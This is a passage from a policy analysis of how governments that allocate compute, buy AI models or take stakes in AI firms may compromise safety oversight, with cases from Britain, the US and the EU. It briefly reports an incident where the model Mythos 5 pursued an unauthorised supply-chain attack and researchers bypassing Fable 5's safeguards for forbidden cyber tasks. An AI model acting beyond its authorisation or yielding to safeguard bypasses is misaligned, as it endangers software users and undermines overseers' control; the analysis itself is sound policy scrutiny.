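UKRI could attach safety conditions to free computing. Its staff already apply fairly intricate conditions under the subsidy rules. They ask companies for project costs and subsidy histories, then work out a different limit for each size of company and type of research. Asking a team that trains a biological model to explain what it left out of the training data would be no harder to administer.

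The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested that safeguard on open-weight protein models, which anyone can download. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the models' training data was effective and selective, but that fine-tuning (further training on new data) might undo it. A condition requiring filtered data would therefore do some good, but officials would also need to ask whether the team planned to release the model.

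The present conditions are much vaguer. Under the 2026 call, one of the four scoring criteria covers ethical and responsible research, including how applicants will manage any problems. The reviewers are other applicants, so an expert on fusion reactors who knows nothing about pathogens could easily give high marks to a well-written plan that missed the main danger.

Officials also steer research through the topics they favour. The 2026 call gives priority to engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. AI safety isn't on the list, though some safety projects might qualify as work on new algorithms or software. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* includes "trust & assurance" among the fund's focus areas, alongside next-generation models and dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. But the fund's four assessment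 criteria are strategic relevance, a pathway to growth, technical quality and need for compute, so a company gets no obvious credit for an excellent plan to prevent misuse.

Choosing which topics to support sometimes settles a disputed safety question. *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced funding for computer access for open-source developers. Outside researchers can inspect openly released models, which benefits safety, but developers can't recall copies once people have downloaded them. A ministry that pays for the computing has taken a position on this trade-off without having to write a rule, consult on it or defend it in court.

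This system can disadvantage critical research even if nobody intends to suppress it. Suppose a university team wants 300,000 hours to show how easily users can strip the safeguards from a model that the Sovereign AI fund supported. The team has to present this as scientific discovery, persuade applicants from other fields that it deserves a place in the top tier, and then get approval from officials, some of whose colleagues backed the company. It may decide not to apply. If it applies and fails, the reason will be hard to establish, because the team may just have been unlucky in the lottery.

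No public evidence suggests that British officials have refused a project because it was embarrassing. The use of a lottery and peer review would make that harder, because officials can't steer a fair lottery and peer reviewers don't work for the minister. The requirement to show previous use of GPUs is probably a greater obstacle for most critics, because established groups meet it more easily. Newcomers can, however, gain experience through the small Gateway awards.

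### The British guarantee

Until July 2026, one junior minister, Narayan, could answer in Parliament for DSIT's computers, its AI testing and its AI policy. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan described the AIRR as free for scientists, public bodies and smaller companies. Asked on another occasion how the government was ensuring responsible development, Narayan cited the Institute and regulation "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief.

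DSIT set out its plans for the machines in the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a year before the break-up. The department criticised earlier allocation for concentrating on keeping machines busy and promised to direct compute to national priorities. Its principles included "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality". General users, large scientific programmes and two parts of the government would each have a route to the machines.

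Action 5 of the roadmap guarantees dedicated access for both the Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the fund, and the Institute. Each allocates its own capacity according to its needs. The Institute's needs include evaluating models and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. DSIT wrote that the Institute had to work "independently, flexibly, and at scale". The Unit would use its compute for the companies and projects it sponsored, to strengthen the British economy. It also had partnerships with the developers Anthropic and Cohere, intended to give Britain what the department called a "stake" in frontier AI.

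DSIT did not say what percentage of compute or how many hours it guaranteed the Institute, or who could change that allocation. The Institute doesn't seem to have published its share either, and tells job applicants only that its staff have "substantial funding and computing resources". The roadmap is a policy paper, so ministers can revise it without passing a law, and DSIT promised to keep adapting the allocation model. The government's website now labels the paper as a publication of the previous administration.

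Six start-ups won computing time from the fund in April 2026. Among them, Prima Mente is training biological models for brain disease, and Twig Bio is training them for industrial biology. Another, Cosine, builds coding agents for defence and other sensitive work, according to the UK government. Some of these models are in fields where the Institute looks for dangers, though nothing suggests that the models themselves are dangerous.

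Six awards of a million hours each would take up about an eighth of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* lists 5,448 chips, which could deliver at most 47.7 million GPU hours a year. Start-ups requested 67 million hours in the fund's first three months, which is 1.4 times that maximum and an average of about 335,000 hours per application. Some applicants may have asked for more than they needed because the hours were free. Demand isn't confined to start-ups, however. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told TechInformed that the first open call drew enough demand in a few weeks to fill the machine for a year.

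Sovereign AI announced the doubling of its start-ups' compute in June but did not say how many hours that meant. In March, Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* had valued start-up access at around £20 million a year. At £2 an hour, a plausible commercial price for such chips, that would be 10 million hours, or a fifth of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, and doubling it would bring it to about two-fifths. The extra hours need not have come from that machine's other users, because the AIRR was also expanding. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists a second machine, Zenith, at Cambridge. But without a figure for the Institute, outsiders can't tell whether its share grew, shrank or stayed the same.

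The Institute is now in the Cabinet Office, and the AIRR seems to have gone to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the business department published the first official evaluation of the AIRR in November. A single secretary of state can therefore no longer quietly move compute hours from the Institute's testers to start-ups. But the Institute now depends for public compute on a department whose main job is economic growth, and its own minister may have to bargain for hours.

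### A fixed share and a discretionary share

How much the missing number matters depends on what happens when requests exceed the machine's capacity. Suppose the machine can supply 48 million hours a year, roughly the maximum for Isambard-AI, and receives requests for 102 million: 67 million from start-ups, 30 million from university researchers and 5 million from the Institute. Of these requests, only the start-ups' figure comes from real applications.

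With a fixed share of 10 per cent, the Institute gets 4.8 million hours, almost everything it wants. If its share is discretionary, officials decide how much it gets. They might cut every request by the same proportion, which would give the Institute 2.4 million hours. If the start-ups then doubled their requests, the Institute would get only 1.4 million, even though its own work hadn't changed.

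Let C be the machine's capacity, s the Institute's fixed share, d its request and D the total of all requests. A fixed share gives it sC hours, and a proportional cut gives it C × d/D. The fixed share is better when

D > d/s.

With these figures, d/s is 50 million hours, only slightly more than the machine can supply, so a fixed share would begin to protect the Institute almost as soon as a queue formed.

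Proportional cuts also reward exaggeration. If the Institute needed 5 million hours but asked for 10 million, it would get 4.5 million, nearly twice what it got by asking honestly. Start-ups can do the same, and they have less reason to worry about what a parliamentary committee would think.

Discretion works better than a fixed share in an emergency. If a developer released a powerful open model and the testers suddenly needed 10 million hours to examine it, sympathetic officials could clear the machine for them, whereas a 10 per cent share would give them less than half of that. A fixed share can also waste capacity. If the Institute used only 3 million hours in a quiet year, 1.8 million would sit idle, nearly enough for two of the fund's largest awards.

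A guaranteed minimum would avoid most of these problems if the Institute could lend its unused hours, recall them at short notice and ask for more in an emergency. UKRI and DSIT already reserve the right to pause ordinary users for urgent work, so recalling hours would require few new procedures. Borrowers would have to accept interruptions, which could set back a long training run.

It also matters whether the minimum is a percentage or a number of hours. DSIT planned to expand the AIRR from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030, where an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. A tenth of the resource would grow from 2.1 exaflops to 42. If officials had instead promised a fixed 2.1 exaflops, they could keep that promise and the Institute would still have only half a per cent of the total by 2030. Even a twentyfold increase may not keep up with the developers, since DSIT forecasts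 in the same roadmap that demand for compute at the frontier will rise 10,000-fold by 2030.

None of these designs would help much if the minister whom a test embarrassed could change the share the following week.

### The American research resource

The American counterpart, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), separates supplying compute from testing models more clearly, but gives private donors a larger role. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, leads NAIRR and does not regulate AI. The federal body that tests frontier models belongs to the Commerce Department, so NSF officials who allocate compute have no direct way to soften a safety test.

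NSF launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 and invited bids for a permanent operations centre in 2025. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center, part of a public university, won the award in September 2026. It will receive $35 million over five years and work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center to build a single website for applicants, support users and coordinate the organisations that provide resources. By the time of the award, the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators.

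NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) keeps separately funded pilot teams, rather than the centre, in charge of reviewing requests and assigning resources for now. The centre has 12 months to submit a plan for handling this work and 24 months to complete any transfer. It can take over the work, propose a new structure or keep the existing teams. NSF does not fund the centre to buy the main computers or run competitions to choose them, so the centre deals with users but does not select the suppliers.

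Fourteen other federal agencies and 28 private partners contributed to the pilot. The founding partners included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. NSF expects the centre to work with the partners' technical representatives, whom it describes as "directly involved in the allocation and utilization" of what their companies donate. A researcher who wanted to use donated credits to look for flaws in a donor's model might therefore need help from the donor's own staff. The company could turn down a project that might embarrass it and cite limited capacity, and the applicant would find it hard to prove that this was not the real reason.

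The conflict-of-interest rules don't cover this problem. NSF's solicitation for bids to run the centre explicitly barred reviewers from judging proposals in which they had a conflict of interest, and it required senior members of each bidding team to list their collaborators and affiliations. It did not appear to set a similar rule for company staff who help to allocate donated resources, or for the centre when it advises users on which machine to choose. The Texas centre has a modest interest in that advice, because it leads a large NSF computing facility that will serve NAIRR users.

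Other parts of the solicitation help indirectly. NSF barred bidders from offering their own money, so a rich company could have applied but could not have won the role by contributing money. The centre must also set up a user forum, independent of the centre, with an elected chair and board. Researchers who suspected that donors were avoiding critical work could compare their experiences there.

Safety research has a firmer place in the American resource than in the British open call, since one of NAIRR's four goals is to advance "interpretability, security, and trust". But the measures of success that NSF suggested are more conventional, and include the number of users, patents, start-ups and conference papers. Under these measures, a team's finding that a donor's model was unsafe would count as one paper at most.

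### EuroHPC and the AI Office

In the European Union, the supplier and the regulator are legally separate but closely related. The supplier, EuroHPC, is its own legal body, based in Luxembourg. It runs the AI Factories, which offer computing and technical help to researchers and start-ups. The regulator, the AI Office, is part of the European Commission.

The Commission also represents the Union on EuroHPC's governing board, alongside the participating countries. The same Commission directorate handles supercomputing and houses the AI Office, so its leaders can welcome a start-up's use of a European supercomputer while their colleagues investigate that start-up's model. Unlike the Institute, the Office has two protections. The participating countries dilute the Commission's influence over allocation, and the AI Act gives the Office powers that reallocating computing time can't remove.

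Britain is also a member of EuroHPC, and DSIT encouraged British researchers and companies to use EuroHPC's machines. A start-up that did not meet a British safety condition might still get public compute through EuroHPC, unless the two programmes shared information about refusals.

### Does shared compute make an evaluator dependent?

An evaluator that gets its computing from a ministry has a reason to stay on good terms with it. If a minister disliked a report on a favoured start-up, officials could give the testers fewer computing hours and blame the queue, without sacking anyone or cutting the Institute's budget. Outsiders probably wouldn't notice, because the Institute's share isn't public. The Institute's leaders might also soften a report without being threatened. This is an argument from incentives, and no known case shows it happening in Britain.

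It also applies to only part of the Institute's work. Evaluators usually test closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, through access that the developers provide, so the Institute could still run many of those tests without Isambard-AI. It needs its own machines to work on open models, run training experiments and try to remove safeguards. A hostile allocator could stop research like the Institute's study of filtered training data, and such research might embarrass a government that pays for open-source developers' computing.

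The opposing argument, that the Institute couldn't afford this capacity without shared compute, seems doubtful for everyday work. At £2 an hour, the 4.8 million hours in the example would cost £9.6 million a year, and the October 2026 budget gave the Institute another £120 million. The argument is stronger for experiments that need thousands of connected chips at once, which are hard to rent at short notice, and for a smaller country whose testers have no such budget.

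Buying from a commercial cloud would also create dependence, in this case on a company. The UK government says the Institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping AI under control, launched with up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon's computing arm. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, whose models the Institute tests, so researchers who rely on those credits have no obvious reason to trust Amazon to be more neutral than a ministry.

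Security is another reason for the Institute to control some machines itself. In October 2026, AISI published an investigation of an incident at the Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, an attempt to compromise software that other people rely on. Testers working with such models need to be able to isolate a system and shut it down without consulting an outside owner of the machines.

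The Institute is probably better off with public compute than without it, as long as it can buy a reasonable amount elsewhere. It is dependent mainly because its share is secret and easy to change. Ministers could reduce both problems without giving the Institute any legal powers. They could publish its guaranteed percentage, fix it for several years and explain any cut to Parliament. Start-ups and universities would lose some flexibility in busy years. Publishing the percentage alone would cost almost nothing and would let outsiders see whether the Institute's hours fell after an unwelcome report.

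## When the regulator is also a large customer

A government can influence AI developers by withholding the compute it allocates or by refusing to buy from them, but as a customer it also comes to rely on what it has bought. During 2026, American agencies bought models from some of the companies whose models they tested and restricted. Lawsuits have made part of those dealings public.

### How buying can distort a safety decision

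An agency may tolerate a dangerous model because it wants what the model can do. The temptation is greatest in cybersecurity, because an intelligence agency can use the same ability to find software flaws that criminals would abuse. In the earlier decision model, a regulator concerned only with safety stops a model when its expected harm, D, exceeds the cost of stopping, C. Let B be the benefit the agency gets from using the model itself, and w the extra weight it gives that benefit. The agency stops the model only when

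D > C + wB.

C already covers the loss to every user, including the government, so the agency counts its own loss twice. If B also grows with the danger, so that B = bD, the rule becomes

D(1 − wb) > C.

With C = £10 million, w = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the threshold rises from £10 million to £40 million. With b = 2, the agency would never stop the model, however dangerous it became.

The agency could keep the model for itself and block its release to everyone else. That would remove much of the harm and preserve the benefit, which may grow if rivals lack the model. A biased buyer might therefore look like a strict regulator. A record of officials overruling their testers because an agency needed the model would be good evidence of the bias. Continued government use of a model that the public can't have is weaker evidence, because trained staff on an isolated network may be able to use it safely.

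A government can also become too dependent on an AI supplier to order its model switched off. If a tax office has built one company's model into its refund system, switching the model off may stop all refunds. Evidence of this dependence would be officials softening a penalty because they needed the product, or punishing an easily replaced supplier more harshly than an essential one for the same fault. A phase-out period is weak evidence by itself, since a careful regulator would allow one anyway.

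A buyer may also use contracts or threats to obtain what it has no legal power to demand. Large customers bargain hard, so a tough contract term doesn't prove that this has happened. The evidence would be stronger if a supplier refused a demand and then suffered a penalty well beyond losing the business, especially if officials' conduct contradicted the reasons they gave.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

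The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the defence department, both buys AI and tests it. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. In July 2025 the department and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. Neither side disputed these facts in the court case that followed. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes their quarrel in detail.

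Anthropic had little practical control over how the military used Claude. The version for national security users records risk scores for prompts, but the company can't see the scores or the prompts, and it can't shut down a deployed model. That left a usage policy, which it could enforce only as a contract. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

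In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI surveillance could do. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

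On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", then gave the company three days to back down. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

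Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform.

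Hegseth's formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

The department had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. A 2010 law lets the secretary exclude suppliers to prevent an adversary from sabotaging military systems. The department had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued mainly that it could not trust the company. Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but considered the department free to choose another supplier.

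The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a 2018 procurement security law. Two of the three judges held on 25 September that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The third, Karen Henderson, dissented. The court had refused in April to suspend the exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing financial harm to one company against judges managing military supply during a war.

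Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In late 2026, the department could still exclude Claude from its systems under the 2018 law, although the California court had ruled against the wider ban on agencies and contractors.

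The department reasonably worried that commanders couldn't plan around a supplier that might not answer the phone. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, that Lin had given this kind of uncertainty too little weight. But the department could have removed the uncertainty by changing suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, without stopping military contractors from using Claude for their own unrelated work.

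### Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. News reports cited in the California case said that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it, even though Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The NSA is the part of the Department of War that collects electronic intelligence and protects government networks. By June, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, there were also reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

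Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It requires officials to create classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that joins can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together.

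The order does not define a trusted partner or set a date by which a model must be released to the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that press reports of a 30-day review before public release were therefore mistaken. A developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

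The NSA thus became responsible for testing the models and judging which ones qualified, while reportedly using one of the most powerful in its own intelligence work. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on adopting AI for national security. The memorandum directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA's director would therefore have to judge how dangerous new models were while the agency was under pressure to adopt them.

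There are good reasons to give the NSA this work anyway. Its staff know a great deal about breaking into computers, and keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them. Early access also gives officials time to repair government systems before attackers get similar tools. The Congressional Research Service thought the reviews might catch vulnerabilities sooner but would leave gaps if major developers stayed out or the criteria were too narrow. The criteria are narrow in one respect, because the benchmarks measure cyber capabilities and so might not cover a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens.

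The order gives no leading role to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tested frontier models under agreements with developers. It only requires officials to consult the head of CAISI's parent agency. Days after the signing, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

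### Fable, GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available counterpart, Fable 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it suspended both models for everyone.

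Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the company in an open letter. An unnamed White House official said in Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

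Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. The administration had used export law to obtain promises about future models within a month of disclaiming any compulsory scheme.

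The Commerce Department acted as the rule maker here and also houses a tester, CAISI. Officials have not published any CAISI test that prompted the restriction. It is also unclear whether agencies that used Mythos lost access during the 19 days.

On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes the company's explanation that the government had requested a limited preview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved an open launch. OpenAI did not say which agency had made the request or what anyone had found in the model. De Mooy reported that roughly 100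 organisations had approved early access and found no published criteria for choosing them.

Officials said in early August that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models covered by the framework among the things outsiders did not know.

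| Step in 2026 | Buyer or user | Tester | Rule maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dispute, January to March | Department of War; GSA and civilian agencies | Department of War and its cloud providers | President; secretary of war |
| Executive Order 14409, June | National security agencies, including the NSA | NSA | NSA designates models; Treasury, NSA and CISA design the framework |
| Fable restriction, June to July | NSA and NASA, as reported users of Mythos | Amazon researchers; no published government test | Commerce Department |
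| GPT-5.6 preview, June to July | Department of War, as an OpenAI customer | Not public | Not public |
| AI contract clause, October | GSA and the agencies it serves | None identified | GSA |

The NSA is part of the Department of War, so that department appears in every role in the table's first two rows except the President's. The government's roles in the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes are much harder to establish.

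### Rules made through purchasing

GSA has written contract terms for AI companies in general. It circulated a draft clause, revised it after industry objections and published the new version as a proposed rule in June. Contractors would have had to pass the clause's requirements on to their own suppliers, so a company that never dealt with the government might still have had to meet them. A buyer can put such duties in a contract without the law a regulator would need to impose them on an industry, and companies can decide whether they want the business.

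Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Nvidia argued that the rule would exclude open models because their publishers might never handle government data and could not meet the requirements. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it did not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to issue a government-wide one. A coalition of contractors said that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality, disclose as many of its intermediate steps as GSA wanted or stop commercial providers' staff from reviewing content.

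GSA had an understandable reason to restrict human review, since agencies don't want a company's employees reading their data. But developers find some misuse by having staff read suspicious conversations. Under the restriction, government users would avoid a check that other customers face, much as military users of Claude already do.

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported on 1 October that the agency had adopted the clause before completing formal rulemaking. It used a "deviation", an authorised departure from the standard purchasing regulations. The clause took effect on 19 October and included some changes that industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Some of the companies and groups that had commented were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

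Purchasing standards are an ordinary and lawful tool. Certain government business requires the federal cloud security certification that Claude received in June 2025, and few people would want agencies to store sensitive data without one. A supplier that dislikes GSA's clause can decline the contract, and some companies warned that they might look for government work outside GSA. Anthropic had much less freedom in February, because refusing the Department of War's terms also threatened its business with every military contractor.

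The disputed parts of GSA's clause also have little to do with safety oversight. Companies argued mostly about neutrality, data and responsibility for other firms' models, rather than about models that help users attack computers or make weapons. An agency could require independent safety testing in the same kind of contract, but the requirement would apply only to companies that wanted government business, and officials could waive it whenever they badly wanted a product.

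### Is it licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created licensing without a law. In its view, OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar argument and adds that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to win approval. Just Security is more worried that big developers will like the arrangement. They help design the framework and choose the trusted partners, so they could use it to keep smaller rivals out.

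Supporters of early access can answer that governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. De Mooy, who criticises the framework's secrecy, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle. The Center for American Progress concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

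The critics' case about procedure is stronger than their case about motive. After the Fable restriction, developers could not safely treat a government request as optional, and without published criteria they could not know how to satisfy one. Export control law gave the Commerce Department some legal basis for acting, but the Atlantic Council notes that such controls normally target particular uses, such as developing a weapon, rather than an entire public service. None of this shows that officials restricted the models to serve the government's interests as a customer.

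### Did the buyer's interest change a safety decision?

The evidence is strongest for the use of threats. Hegseth made a demand, Anthropic refused it, and the penalties began the next day. The penalties extended to contractors' unrelated business. Michael kept negotiating with Anthropic just after calling it an unacceptable threat. The appeals court disagreed with Lin about the law, but its opinion describes the same order of events.

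As a customer, the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's safety limits because they restricted what it could do with the product. Anthropic kept the limits and lost the business, but the pressure may have worked better on other companies. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and those suppliers now know that raising them can lose them business. Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that the appeals ruling put companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

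There is also some evidence of dependence. The Department of War gave itself six months to stop using a product it described as an unacceptable threat. That could be prudence, since software shouldn't be removed from military systems overnight. But prudence doesn't as easily explain why the NSA reportedly began deploying a new Anthropic model less than two months after Trump's ban. The government seems to have wanted the model more than it feared the company, which weakens the claim that Anthropic was too untrustworthy to be a supplier.

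No public record shows an official clearing a dangerous model because an agency wanted to use it. In June the government was stricter than either Anthropic or OpenAI wanted. Officials may have feared cyberattacks, as they had reason to. Or they may have been willing to restrict everyone else's access while agencies kept their own. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations without knowing what the tests found and which agencies kept using the models.

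Comparing the two companies also doesn't settle whether the government favoured a cooperative supplier, though the outcomes suggest it did. The public lost access to Anthropic's model, Fable, for 19 days while the company was fighting the government in court. OpenAI, which had signed a contract for classified work, waited 12 days for a broad launch. But Fable was already public when researchers reported a way around its safeguards, while OpenAI agreed to delay a model it had not yet released. Officials with no interest in either company's products might also have treated the two cases differently from each other.

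De Mooy proposed that the government publish each year how many models it reviews, how long the reviews take and what the results are. If officials also stated which agencies were using each model when it was reviewed, outsiders could begin to check whether the government treats its own suppliers more leniently. Officials could publish all of this without revealing any of the classified tests.

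## When the regulator also owns shares in AI companies

A shareholder gains or loses on every decision that moves the company's value, while an agency that buys a model cares mainly about decisions that affect the products it uses. A launch delay, a copyright ruling and the approval of a rival's model would all change the value of the shares. In the summer of 2026, while officials in Washington were holding back models from OpenAI and Anthropic, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed that the public own part of such companies.

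### What a delay would cost the state

The most specific offer came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI's March funding round valued the company at $852 billion, so the stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion.

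Suppose officials delay a model for safety reasons and the delay cuts OpenAI's value by a tenth, or $85.2 billion. The tenth is only an assumption, and a short delay might reduce the value much less. The state's shares would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, and this loss would replace the seller's revenue, R, in the earlier decision model. If officials gave the loss a weight of 0.1, the expected harm would have to exceed the cost of stopping by about $430 million before they acted. If the state owned half of the company, as Sanders proposed, the expected harm would have to exceed that cost by about $4.3 billion at the same weight.

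Officials might ignore the loss, because it is less than 0.1 per cent of annual federal spending and a government can wait for the price to recover. But OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially to list on the stock market. Once their shares were trading, officials could see the price fall within minutes of announcing a delay. Dividends would make the loss even more visible. Senator Sanders's office valued his proposed fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. If payments followed the fund's value, a 10 per cent fall would cost a family of four $400 a year.

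Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share, which would reduce the temptation to favour one of them. If $60 billion of OpenAI's lost value went to its rivals, a state with 5 per cent of every lab would lose only about $1.3 billion from the delay, instead of $4.3 billion. But rivals inside the fund can't take the lost business when a rule delays them all. If the labs were worth $3 trillion together and each lost a tenth of its value, the fund would lose $15 billion. A state that owns part of every lab therefore has more reason to resist a rule that slows the whole industry than one that delays a single lab. It might also favour the labs over developers outside the fund, such as publishers of open models.

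### The American stakes and proposals

In August 2025 the federal government converted grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip manufacturing, into 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 a share. By July 2026 the share price had risen nearly 400 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. The column *Uncle Sam considers buying a seat on the Titanic* attributes the stake to the Commerce Department, which also tests frontier models and used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

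Intel's competitors Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling chips to China, in exchange for export licences. This arrangement resembles the seller's fee in the decision model more than a shareholding does. On $10 billion of sales, the government would receive $1.5 billion if it granted the licences and nothing if it refused them on security grounds.

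These deals were part of a wider policy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). None of them was a leading AI developer.

Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials since early 2025, and OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order on testing frontier models, Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and give the public votes and board seats. Three days later Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies and make Americans partners in the "revolution". Altman met Sanders and supported the principle but not the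 50 per cent rate, according to an Associated Press report carried by Euronews (2026).

News of the 5 per cent offer came in early July, six days after OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman had reportedly raised the idea of the stake with Trump, the treasury secretary and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had also reportedly warned him not to release the model without approval. Less than a week after the news, the administration approved an open launch.

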